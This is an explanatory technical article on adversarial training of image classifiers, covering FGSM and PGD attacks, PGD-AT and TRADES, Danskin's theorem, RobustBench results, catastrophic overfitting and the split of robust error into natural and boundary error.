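# Adversarial training with PGD-AT and TRADES, and the limits of perturbing each sample independently

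## What is adversarial training meant to prevent?

Adversarial training trains a machine-learning classifier so that small, deliberately chosen changes to an input do not change its answer. An ordinary image classifier has almost no resistance to such changes. Someone who knows the network's internals can make it misclassify a photograph with changes too small for a person to notice. The two standard methods are PGD-AT, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues introduced in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), and TRADES, which Hongyang Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019. Both search for a damaging version of each training image separately, regardless of the rest of the data set. Researchers have since studied what that search misses and why networks trained this way do worse on ordinary images.

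### Classifiers, losses and gradients

An image classifier takes a list of pixel values x and returns a score for each class. The softmax function turns the scores z₁, …, z_k into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three classes become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier's answer is the class with the highest probability.

Training also needs a single number that measures how wrong a prediction is. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the classifier gives to the correct class. With the scores above, the loss is 0.41 if the first class is correct and 2.41 if the third is.

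The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a close relative that compares two whole sets of probabilities, p and q:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The KL divergence is zero when p and q are equal and positive otherwise. Swapping p and q can change its value. With p = (0.9, 0.1) and q = (0.6, 0.4) it is 0.23, and with the two swapped it is 0.31. If p puts all its weight on the correct class, the KL divergence equals the cross-entropy loss. TRADES uses the more general form because it compares a classifier's predictions on two versions of the same image.

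Training lowers the loss by gradient descent. Each step computes how the loss changes with each of the network's parameters, written θ, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. An attacker can apply the same method to the input, holding the parameters fixed and changing the image to increase the loss, as Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues explain in their lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (2018). The gradient of the loss with respect to the input, ∇ₓL(θ, x, y), where y is the correct label, has one entry per pixel value, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. Backpropagation, which already computes the gradients for training, can compute this gradient with little computation.

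### Which changes count

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) uses the field's standard illustration, in which a network correctly labels a picture of a panda but mislabels a second picture that looks identical.

The literature mostly uses two measures of how much an image has been changed. The ℓ∞ norm of a change is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the change's Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. The images that can be reached by a change of norm at most ε form a ball of radius ε around the original image. The ℓ∞ ball is shaped like a box, because the attacker can change every pixel value at the same time, each by up to ε in either direction. Inside an ℓ2 ball, the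 attacker can change a few pixels a lot or all of them very little.

The threat model specifies the allowed changes and the attacker's knowledge. A white-box attacker has the network's architecture and weights, and so can compute its gradients. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, assume this attacker knows everything about the defence except the outcomes of its random choices at test time. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. The white-box assumption is harsh, but a defence that withstands a white-box attacker also withstands any attacker who knows less.

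Much of the evidence comes from two small data sets, CIFAR-10 and the simpler MNIST. CIFAR-10 (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*) has 60,000 colour images in ten classes such as frog, ship and truck, with 10,000 set aside for testing. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. MNIST (LeCun, Cortes and Burges, *The MNIST Database*) has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels in shades of grey.

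On CIFAR-10, the usual ℓ∞ radius is 8/255, which is 8 steps on the 0-to-255 scale of a stored pixel, or about 0.031 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The usual ℓ2 radius is 0.5. On MNIST, the usual ℓ∞ radius is 0.3, nearly ten times larger, but a person can still read the digits after such a change because they are almost pure black and white. An ℓ∞ radius above 0.5 would be too large because, as Mądry and colleagues point out, an attacker could then turn any image into a uniform grey square, which no classifier could be expected to label correctly.

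### Measuring robustness

Natural accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly under attack. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) defines this strictly, counting an image only if the classifier is right for every change in the allowed set. Computing that exactly is NP-hard even for a single-layer network, so researchers run an attack and report the share of images on which the attack failed, which is an upper bound on robust accuracy. A weak attack, or a good one with a badly chosen step size, makes a classifier look more robust than it is. A reported robust accuracy means little without the name of the attack and the radius of the allowed set.

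Croce and colleagues use AutoAttack as their standard test. It runs four attacks in sequence, three that use gradients and one that only queries the classifier, and each attack works on the images that survived the ones before. Their public leaderboard, RobustBench, had these entries for CIFAR-10 in April 2026:

| Training | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack, ℓ∞, 8/255) |
|---|---|---|
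| Ordinary | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| PGD-AT (2017) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| TRADES (2019) | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| Top-ranked entry | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The comparison is not controlled, because the networks differ in size, the TRADES figure is for a marginally smaller radius (0.031), and the top entry trained on an extra 300 million synthetic images. Adversarial training is meant to fix the ordinary network's score of zero in the first row. That network also scores zero on RobustBench's ℓ2 leaderboard, at radius 0.5.

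Even AutoAttack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. One network on the same ℓ∞ list had 18.50% accuracy under AutoAttack, but 7.40% after a rerun that included 30 restarts of the query-only attack.

The choice of 8/255 as the radius is disputed. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that AutoAttack's changes at this radius are unrealistically strong, because simple detectors pick out the altered images almost perfectly. It also reports that gradient-based attacks seem to become easier to detect as image resolution rises. This is a fair objection to using 8/255 to model a stealthy attacker, but it matters less when comparing training methods, since all methods are tested the same way. Croce and colleagues themselves treat robustness to small ℓ∞ and ℓ2 changes as necessary but not sufficient.

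### Why tiny changes add up

A linear classifier shows how a change of only 3% per pixel value can matter. Suppose it computes one score, w·x + b, from the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image x, and labels the image "ship" if the score is positive and "truck" if it is negative. Suppose also that every weight in w is either +0.01 or −0.01. Adding a change δ to the image shifts the score by w·δ.

An attacker who wants to raise the score, with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, should raise every pixel value whose weight is positive and lower every one whose weight is negative, each by the full 8/255. Every pixel value then adds 0.01 × 0.0314, or about 0.0003. There are 3,072 of these contributions and they all point the same way, so the score moves by

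$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \frac{8}{255} \times 30.72 \approx 0.96$$

Now let a coin toss decide the direction for each pixel value. The image changes by exactly as much, but most of the contributions cancel, and the typical shift (its standard deviation) is

$$\varepsilon \sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2} \approx \frac{8}{255} \times 0.554 \approx 0.017$$

The chosen change is about 55 times as effective as the random one. This ratio is the square root of 3,072, the number of values in the image, so the gap widens as images get larger. The chosen change is enough to get a truck with a score of −0.5 classified as a ship. Random noise of the same size would do this only if its effect on the score were almost 29 standard deviations above average.

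How far an attacker can shift the score also depends on the choice of norm. The attacker's ℓ∞ change has a Euclidean length of about 1.74, far outside the usual ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5. Within that ball, an attacker can shift the score by at most about 0.28.

### From the first examples to the broken defences

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They used a general-purpose optimiser to search for the smallest ℓ2 change that would make a network assign an image to a chosen class. For every network and image they tried, they found a change that was hard to see. In one set of altered photographs, a network classified every image as "ostrich", although the photographs showed different things. On MNIST, changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced a network's accuracy to 0%. Much stronger random noise,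 with a standard deviation of 1, made the digits barely legible, but about half were still labelled correctly.

The examples also transferred between models, so the problem is not specific to one training run. Szegedy and colleagues made a set of them against a linear classifier, with an average distortion of 0.14, and tested them on a separately trained network with two hidden layers. The network misclassified 48.1% of them. Random noise twice as large caused a 5% error rate in the same network.

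The 2013 search was slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

In FGSM, the attacker computes the gradient once, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every pixel value by ε in the direction that raises the loss. This is the attack from the linear example, with the gradient in place of the weights, and for a linear two-class model it finds the true worst case. A logistic regression that misclassified 1.6% of clean images of threes and sevens misclassified 99% of FGSM images at radius 0.25. In a deep network, FGSM only approximates the worst case, but often closely enough to fool the network. Mądry and colleagues found that FGSM at radius 0.3 reduced an MNIST network's accuracy from 99.2%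 to 6.4%.

Goodfellow and colleagues took FGSM's success as evidence that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this directly and found evidence against it. An image and its FGSM version usually lie in different linear regions of the network, and the network's output changes slope more often along the FGSM direction than along a random one. The calculation for linear classifiers still holds, and FGSM still works, but linearity is at best an incomplete explanation of why deep networks fail.

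Training on images with random noise gave MNIST networks little protection against worst-case changes. Goodfellow and colleagues used noise of the same maximum size as the attack, and the networks still misclassified 86% to 90% of FGSM images. Training on FGSM images cut the error on those images from 89.4% to 17.9%. But Mądry and colleagues found that at larger radii, a network trained on FGSM images overfits to them and has no resistance to PGD, which takes many small gradient steps instead of one large one.

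Other researchers tried to deny the attacker a usable gradient. One such defence, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a string of bits. In an example from Zhang's (2025) lecture *Adversarial Robustness*, 0.13 becomes 0111111111. This encoding is a step function with no useful derivative, so a gradient attack stalls, but the network's mistakes remain. Athalye and colleagues found them by running the network forwards as usual and substituting a smooth approximation for the steps when computing the gradient. Against defences that randomly resize or pad the image, they averaged the gradient over many random draws.

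Athalye and colleagues applied these techniques to nine ICLR 2018 defences that were meant to withstand a white-box attacker but had no mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on spoiled gradients. The new attacks broke six of those completely and one partially, and they reduced the accuracy of thermometer encoding, used alone, to 0% on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.031. The other two defences were forms of adversarial training. One was PGD-AT, which kept 47% accuracy at that radius, and they found nothing in their experiments that contradicted its designers' reported results.

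### Pointwise attacks

All of these attacks work on one image at a time. Mądry and colleagues define the allowed set of changes for each data point, and Wong (2022), in the lecture notes *Adversarial*, calls the resulting changes "per-example". Another word for this is *pointwise*: every sample gets its own perturbation, chosen without regard to the others, and every perturbation has the same radius. For n images, the most damage such an attacker can do is

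$$\max_{\|\delta_1\|\le\varepsilon,\;\dots,\;\|\delta_n\|\le\varepsilon}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n L(\theta, x_i+\delta_i, y_i) \;=\; \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x_i+\delta_i, y_i)$$

The two sides are equal because no δᵢ limits any other, so the joint search splits into n separate ones. This independence also means that a pointwise attacker cannot transfer unused budget between images. If the classifier already mislabels one image unperturbed, and another would need a change of 9/255 to be mislabeled, both still get 8/255, which is too little for the second. A distributional adversary, which has one total budget for the whole data set, could use the first image's allowance on the second.

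## How does PGD adversarial training make and use a worst-case example?

PGD-AT takes the pointwise attacker's problem and puts it inside the training objective. Mądry and colleagues write the objective as

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

D is the distribution that images and labels come from, and 𝔼 is the average over it, in practice the average over the training set. This objective lowers the average of the worst loss inside each image's ball, whereas ordinary training lowers the average loss on the images themselves. The max is the inner maximisation, the search for the allowed change that gives the highest loss, and the min is training. Problems of this form go back to the statistician Abraham Wald in the 1930s and 1940s. FGSM training also fits the formula, with the inner search done in one step.

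The objective covers every allowed attack. If the largest cross-entropy loss in an image's ball is below 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), the classifier gives the correct class more than half the probability throughout the ball, and no allowed change can fool it. But this holds only for the true maximum. A search that finds no loss above 0.5 does not rule out a loss of 3 elsewhere in the ball, so the method depends on how good the search is.

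### One training step

The search method is projected gradient descent (PGD). It is called descent even though the attacker increases the loss, because increasing the loss is the same as decreasing its negative. PGD applies the following steps to each image in a batch.

1. Add a random change to the image, drawn uniformly from the ball.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image at the current point. Move every pixel value by a fixed step α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
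3. Project back into the ball. For an ℓ∞ ball this only means clipping: any pixel value that has moved more than ε from the original goes back to exactly ε away. Pixel values must also stay in their valid range.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.

In symbols, with Π for the projection,

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

Training then takes one ordinary gradient step on θ, using the final points in place of the original images and keeping the original labels. The next batch gets its own search against the updated network.

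Mądry and colleagues used 7 steps of 2/255 at radius 8/255 for CIFAR-10, and 40 steps of 0.01 at radius 0.3 for MNIST. They ran only one search each time training visited an image, because the image gets a new random start on every visit.

An image with just two pixel values is enough to show the projection at work. Let a and b be the changes to the two values in units of 1/255, so that both must stay between −8 and 8. Suppose that inside this square the loss rises and falls with

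$$10a + ab - 5b$$

The gradient is then (10 + b, a − 5). Raising the first pixel value always raises the loss. For the second, the right direction depends on the first: lowering b helps while a is below 5, and raising it helps once a is above 5. Here is PGD with steps of 2/255 from a random start at (2, −3):

| Step | Gradient | After the step | After projection | Loss (arbitrary units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
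| Start | | | (2, −3) | 29 |
| 1 | (7, −3) | (4, −5) | (4, −5) | 45 |
| 2 | (5, −1) | (6, −7) | (6, −7) | 53 |
| 3 | (3, 1) | (8, −5) | (8, −5) | 65 |
| 4 | (5, 3) | (10, −3) | (8, −3) | 71 |
| 5 | (7, 3) | (10, −1) | (8, −1) | 77 |
| 6 | (9, 3) | (10, 1) | (8, 1) | 83 |
| 7 | (11, 3) | (10, 3) | (8, 3) | 89 |

The second pixel value reverses direction at step 3. From step 4 on, each step moves the first value outside the square and the projection returns it to 8, while the second keeps moving along the edge.

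At the unaltered image the gradient is (10, −5), so FGSM jumps to (8, −8). This moves the second pixel value the wrong way, and the loss is only 56. PGD finds a much higher loss, but it would need three more steps to reach the true maximum of 104 at the corner (8, 8).

### Why the update can ignore the search

The worst-case image depends on the parameters θ, so a small change in θ may make a different δ the worst one. The update nevertheless treats the δ that PGD found as a constant, which is not obviously justified.

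The usual justification is a theorem that Danskin proved in 1966. Let φ(θ) be the maximum of g(θ, δ) over all δ in a set S. The theorem needs S to be compact (closed and bounded, for our purposes), and it needs g to have a gradient in θ that varies continuously with both θ and δ. Then the rate at which φ changes as θ moves in a direction h is

$$\varphi'(\theta; h) = \max_{\delta^*\in S^*(\theta)} h\cdot\nabla_\theta\, g(\theta,\delta^*)$$

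where S*(θ) is the set of all the δ that attain the maximum. If there is exactly one, φ has an ordinary gradient, equal to the gradient of g with δ held at that maximiser. Near θ, the worst-case loss and the loss at that one δ agree to first order, so the update may follow the second to lower the first.

The ball is compact, but most real networks don't meet the requirement that the loss be continuously differentiable. They use ReLU units, which output the larger of their input and zero, so the gradient jumps where the input is zero. Mądry and colleagues argue that the points where this happens take up no volume, so training should never land exactly on one, which seems reasonable in practice.

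PGD finds only approximate, local maxima. One defense is that a local maximum is the true maximum of some smaller region around it, so the update still lowers the loss at that adversarial example. This is weaker than lowering the worst-case loss over the whole ball. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that the update direction can be misleading when the search stops well short of the maximum, and that people generally do stop it early.

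When several perturbations δ tie for the highest loss, moving θ against the gradient at one of them may not reduce the worst-case loss. Latorre, Krawczuk and Dadi (2023) showed this by counterexample in *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training*, contradicting a corollary by Mądry and colleagues that the gradient at any maximiser, unique or not, gives a descent direction. The corollary's proof establishes that the worst-case loss rises if θ moves along the gradient, and concludes that it must fall if θ moves the other way. That follows for a smooth function but not for a maximum over several functions, because moving the other way can make a different δ the maximiser.

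Cevher's lecture slides, *Challenges in Robust Machine Learning*, give an example in which the maximum of θδ over δ between −1 and 1 is |θ|. At θ = 0, every δ attains this maximum. If we choose δ = 1, the gradient with respect to θ is 1, so the update moves θ below zero and increases |θ|.

The same thing can happen at points that, unlike θ = 0 in that example, can still be improved. Suppose two changes to an image tie for the worst loss, and the gradients of their losses in a two-parameter network are (1, 2) and (1, −2). A gradient descent step on the first loss moves along (−1, −2). This lowers the first loss at a rate of 5 but raises the second at a rate of 3, so the worst-case loss rises. Moving along (−1, 0) lowers both. By Danskin's formula, a direction lowers the worst-case loss only if it lowers the loss at every tied maximiser, which can't be determined from the gradient at just one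 of them.

How much this matters for real training is unclear. Cevher reports that searches from different starting points find clearly different changes with similar losses. Exact ties are presumably rare, but because a training step has a finite size, near-ties can cause the same trouble. Latorre and colleagues built an alternative update from a correct reading of the theorem. With this update, robustness on CIFAR-10 rose faster early in training for networks with smooth units and no batch normalisation (layers that rescale a network's internal values using statistics of the current batch). Ordinary PGD training still did better for networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, the standard kind, and Latorre and colleagues say that current theory cannot explain why.

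So Danskin's theorem motivates the update but does not guarantee it. The better argument for the update is that Mądry and colleagues saw the loss on adversarial examples fall steadily during training on both data sets. Even that is not guaranteed in general. In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) studied an idealised version in which the attacker and classifier take turns giving their best response to each other. They proved that this process may never converge, even for a linear classifier, although the game has a unique equilibrium with a robust classifier. Xu, Li and colleagues argue that training samples in different batches can conflict, causing gradient descent to cycle.

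### Many maxima of similar height

The loss inside a ball is a function of thousands of variables with many local maxima, so in 2017 there was good reason to expect PGD to get stuck at a low one. Earlier work had assumed that the inner maximisation was intractable and used a linear approximation instead. To test this, Mądry and colleagues took five example images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, started PGD from 100,000 random points in the ball, and ran each search until the loss stopped rising. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, on both ordinary and adversarially trained networks, and were much lower on the adversarially trained ones.

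These searches ended at different points. The maxima were about as far apart as two random points in the ball, which for a CIFAR-10 image at radius 8/255 is a Euclidean distance of about 1.4. The angles between the changes were close to 90°. The loss dipped in the middle of the straight line between two maxima but stayed well above the loss at a random point. Some successful changes pointed against the gradient at the original image, so no single step along that gradient could have found them.

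If the loss has many separate local maxima of nearly the same height, it hardly matters which one PGD reaches, and one random start per image is enough for training. The experiment can't rule out a higher maximum, as Mądry and colleagues acknowledge, because all 100,000 searches followed gradients and could have missed a tall, narrow peak that few starting points lead to. Five images is also a small sample, even with that many restarts.

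### How robust the networks were

The MNIST network was small, with two convolutional layers and one large fully connected layer. The CIFAR-10 network was a residual network, a deep design with shortcut connections between layers, widened by a factor of 10. Under white-box attacks at the training radius (0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10), Mądry and colleagues measured these accuracies:

| Data set | Attack | Accuracy |
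|---|---|---|
| MNIST | None | 98.8% |
| MNIST | FGSM | 95.6% |
| MNIST | PGD, 40 steps | 93.2% |
| MNIST | PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | None | 87.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 56.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |

PGD-AT came close to solving MNIST at that radius, but on CIFAR-10 the network still misclassified more than half of the attacked images. That was still an improvement over ordinary training, which gave the same architecture 3.5% accuracy under the 20-step attack. PGD-AT also lowered accuracy on unaltered images by about 8 points, from 95.2%.

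Attackers without access to the network did much worse. The CIFAR-10 network was 64.2% accurate on seven-step PGD examples made on an independently trained copy and 86.0% accurate, barely below its natural accuracy, on examples made on an ordinarily trained copy.

Only 3 of the 32 filters in the MNIST network's first layer were active, and each had a single non-zero weight. Such a filter rescales the image, and the ReLU after it sets everything below a threshold to zero, so a change of at most 0.3 to a dark pixel often has no effect. This works well for images that are nearly black and white, which helps explain why MNIST was so much easier than CIFAR-10. But these filters alone did not make a network robust. Mądry and colleagues built the same features into networks by hand and trained them without adversarial examples, and a simple PGD attack fooled those networks on every test image.

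### Why FGSM training failed

FGSM examples take much less compute to make than PGD examples, but a radius of 8/255 is already large enough for a network to overfit to them. The wide CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained on FGSM examples had 90.3% natural accuracy, 95.1% accuracy under FGSM and 0.0% under 7-step PGD.

The middle number is strange because the network did better on attacked images than on unaltered ones. For a given network, FGSM produces exactly one example per image, always a full step from the original. A network can learn to recognise those examples and classify them correctly without becoming robust anywhere else in the ball. The problem is less severe at smaller radii, where the loss is often close to linear across the ball, so FGSM lands near the points that PGD would find.

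*SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) examined this failure by attacking such a network, trained at radius 8/255, with FGSM steps of different sizes. The network's accuracy was unexpectedly high under steps of 6/255 but dropped sharply under smaller steps of 2/255. Just before the collapse, the decision boundary (the surface where the classifier's answer changes) starts to wrap around the original image and its FGSM version, leaving a region between them where the classifier is unreliable. PGD's smaller steps land in this region, which FGSM's single step skips.

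### Why the networks had to be large

A network must be large enough to fit strong adversarial examples, or training on them won't help. A straight line may separate a set of points, but a boundary that separates the boxes around those points has to bend around the corners. Mądry and colleagues tested the effect of network size on MNIST, starting with a very small network, whose convolutional layers had 2 and 4 filters, and repeatedly doubling its size. With PGD training, the small networks gave the same class for every image, although ordinary training could make them accurate. As the networks grew, the loss on adversarial examples fell.

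On CIFAR-10 the comparison was between the standard residual network and the one 10 times wider:

| PGD-trained network | Natural accuracy | PGD, 20 steps, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 79.4% | 43.7% |
| 10 times wider | 87.3% | 45.8% |

The extra width raised natural accuracy by almost 8 points but robust accuracy by only about 2. Capacity was clearly necessary, but these results are not evidence that wider networks alone would have closed the rest of the gap.

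### Is PGD a "universal" adversary?

Because many PGD searches ended at similar losses, Mądry and colleagues called PGD a "universal" first-order adversary, meaning that a network robust to PGD should be robust to any attack that relies on gradients of the loss. Their PGD-trained networks also resisted the other attacks they tried, but they called it a conjecture that no other gradient-based attack would find significantly better maxima.

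They also set up a good test of it. They released their trained networks and invited anyone to attack them. *MNIST challenge* (2017), the public leaderboard for the first network, ran until May 2022, and its white-box results at radius 0.3 include these:

| Attack | Year | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 100 steps, one run | 2017 | 92.52% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 50 restarts | 2017 | 89.62% |
| Square Attack, which uses no gradients | 2020 | 88.25% |
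| Best entry (Guided Local Attack) | 2021 | 88.00% |

Nearly four years of attempted attacks lowered accuracy only 1.6 points below the result of PGD with 50 restarts. The CIFAR-10 network held up similarly over a shorter period. In the *CIFAR10 challenge* (2017), 20-step PGD reduced accuracy to 47.04%, the same attack with 10 restarts reduced it to 45.21%, and the best attack as of August 2018 reduced it to 44.71%.

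For these two networks, the conjecture was roughly right, as long as "PGD" means PGD with many restarts. A single run on MNIST overstated the network's robustness by 4.5 points. An attack that uses no gradients also did better than 50 restarts of PGD, which counts slightly against the idea that gradients are what matter.

The wider claim that robustness to PGD means robustness to all gradient-based attacks cannot be relied on for arbitrary networks. Both challenge networks had trained on PGD examples, whereas the spoiled-gradient defences that Athalye and colleagues broke could stall a standard gradient attack without being robust. PGD also maximises a stand-in, the cross-entropy loss. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) point out in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that the attacker wants a classification error, and the change with the highest loss need not cause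 one. Later attacks exploit this and other weaknesses in the search.

### The cost, and ways to lower it

Each PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, and the parameter update needs one more of each. With 7 steps, a batch takes 8 forward-backward passes, where ordinary training takes 1. With the 40 steps used for MNIST, it takes 41. This is feasible on small images, but Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, considered it impractical on ImageNet, a data set of more than a million full-size photographs.

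Shafahi and colleagues sped up adversarial training by computing the gradient for the parameters and the gradient for the image in one backward pass, since the two share most of their computation. Their method, "free" training, uses these gradients to update the network and the perturbation together, and repeats this several times on the same batch. It cuts the number of passes over the data set by the same factor, which keeps the total computation at the level of ordinary training. Free training reached robustness comparable to PGD-AT on CIFAR-10 and could run 7 to 30 times faster than other strong methods. According to *Fast is better than free* (2020), however, it still took more than 10 hours on CIFAR-10, where ordinary training takes minutes, and two days on ImageNet, where ordinary training takes hours.

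Other methods reduce the computation in different parts of the search. YOPO ("You Only Propagate Once") uses the fact that, with the parameters fixed, the perturbation interacts directly only with the first layer. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) explains that YOPO computes the gradient at that layer's output and reuses it over several attack steps, which avoids many passes through the full network. The method in *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2019) keeps each image's perturbation from one pass over the data to the next, so each search starts where the last one ended. This works because adversarial examples usually still fool a network after it has been slightly updated.

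Going back to a single step takes the least compute. *Fast is better than free* revived FGSM training by adding a random start, which gives the network more varied examples to learn from. This can prevent the failure Mądry and colleagues saw, but not reliably. Training may go well for many passes over the data, and then, often within a single pass, accuracy under PGD drops to nearly zero while accuracy under FGSM rises sharply. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting. Natural accuracy does not fall, so monitoring only natural and FGSM accuracy will not reveal the problem.

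Teymourian and colleagues group the many proposed remedies by approach. Some add more noise to the starting point, some penalise changes in the gradient's direction inside the ball, and others, including their own method, SORA, adapt the step size during training. SORA compares the gradient at the random start with the gradient at the adversarial example, both of which single-step training already computes. If the two are similar, the loss is nearly linear and a long step is safe. When they start to differ, the loss surface is curving, so SORA shortens the steps in the next batch.

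In one FGSM training run, a version of this comparison began to fall at about batch 3,775, about 50 batches before PGD and FGSM accuracy visibly separated. Teymourian and colleagues report that SORA prevented the collapse across data sets and architectures with the same settings. If that result holds up, it matters a good deal, because tuning a faster method separately for each data set uses much of the compute it saves.

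### Two methods called PGD-AT

In the original method, the network trains on the adversarial examples and nothing else, as *Robust Local Features for Improving the Generalization of Adversarial Training* (2019) states explicitly. Some later papers use the same name for something different. The "PGD-AT" of Bui, Le and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Wasserstein Distributional Robustness Framework for Adversarial Training*, minimises the average of

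$$c\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) + L(\theta, x, y)$$

where c is a positive weight. The second term is the natural loss, on the unaltered image. *Optimal Transport Regularized Divergences* (2023) likewise describes PGD training as using a mixture of original and adversarial samples. With c = 1, the two losses count equally. One would expect this to help natural accuracy and to hurt robust accuracy somewhat, since part of each update now goes towards images that nobody has attacked.

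Training settings also shift the baseline, possibly by more. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, compared the settings behind more than 20 adversarial training methods and found them highly inconsistent. A slight change in weight decay, a penalty that keeps the parameters small, could lower robust accuracy by more than 7 points. When training stops also matters, because robust accuracy on test images can start to fall while training continues. The table below shows AutoAttack results at radius 8/255 for four CIFAR-10 networks, all labeled PGD-AT. The first row repeats the RobustBench figures for the 2017 network.

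| Version | Natural accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 2017 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Bui and colleagues, with natural-loss term | 86.4% | 42.5% |
| Pang and colleagues, smaller network (ResNet-18) | 82.52% | 48.51% |
| Pang and colleagues, larger network (WRN-34-10) | 86.07% | 52.19% |

The first and last rows both use the original objective and have nearly the same natural accuracy, but their robust accuracy differs by 8 points. The second row is almost 10 points below the last. Because the networks and settings differ, the table can't show how much of that gap comes from the natural-loss term. A new method that beats "PGD-AT" by two or three points may therefore have beaten only a weak version of it, unless both were trained with the same loss, network and settings.

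## What does TRADES change?

PGD-AT trains only on adversarial examples. TRADES combines the ordinary loss on each unaltered image with a penalty for changes in the prediction within the ball around it. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, derived these terms by splitting a classifier's errors under attack into two kinds and bounding each with a quantity that gradient descent can reduce. The derivation covers only two classes, and the multiclass version is a heuristic. Under AutoAttack, TRADES is nine points more accurate than the 2017 PGD-AT network, but only a point or two more accurate when both methods use the same training settings.

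### Natural error and boundary error

In the two-class theory, the label y is +1 or −1. The classifier computes a score f(x) and predicts its sign, so it is right when f(x)y is positive. The decision boundary is where the score is zero.

The robust error R_rob is the probability that an image's ball contains at least one point x′ where the classifier is wrong, meaning f(x′)y ≤ 0. This can happen in two ways:

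- The classifier is wrong about the unaltered image, which belongs to its own ball. The probability of this is the natural error, R_nat.
- The classifier is right about the unaltered image but wrong elsewhere in the ball. The score then reaches zero or changes sign inside the ball, so the image lies within ε of the decision boundary. The probability of this is the *boundary error*, R_bdy.

The two cases exclude each other and leave nothing out, so

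$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}}$$

This holds for any classifier and any data. With more than two classes, the boundary error is the share of images that the classifier gets right but that some allowed change would make it get wrong. It equals natural accuracy minus robust accuracy, so the RobustBench figures for CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255 translate directly:

| Training | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
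|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.22% | 94.78% | 100.0% |
| PGD-AT (2017) | 12.86% | 43.10% | 55.96% |
| TRADES (2019) | 15.08% | 31.84% | 46.92% |
| Top-ranked entry (April 2026) | 6.32% | 19.97% | 26.29% |

AutoAttack can miss adversarial examples, so the true boundary errors of the last three networks may be higher. The TRADES network has a slightly higher natural error than the PGD-AT network but a much lower boundary error.

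### A loss that bounds both errors

Gradient descent can't minimise these errors directly. Each image adds either 0 or 1 to the error count, so a small change to the parameters usually doesn't change the count, and the gradient is zero. Training needs a surrogate loss φ(f(x)y) that falls gradually as the score moves to the correct side, such as the hinge loss, φ(α) = max(1 − α, 0), or the logistic loss, φ(α) = log₂(1 + e^(−α)).

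A surrogate is only useful if minimising it leads to the right answers. The losses that have this property are called *classification-calibrated*. To define them, take an input whose label is +1 with probability η, and give it the score α. Its average loss is

$$C_\eta(\alpha) = \eta\,\varphi(\alpha) + (1-\eta)\,\varphi(-\alpha)$$

Let H(η) be the lowest value of this over all scores, and H⁻(η) the lowest value over scores that are zero or have the wrong sign. The loss is classification-calibrated if H⁻(η) is greater than H(η) for every η other than 1/2, which means that scores that are zero or have the wrong sign can't do as well as the best scores with the right sign.

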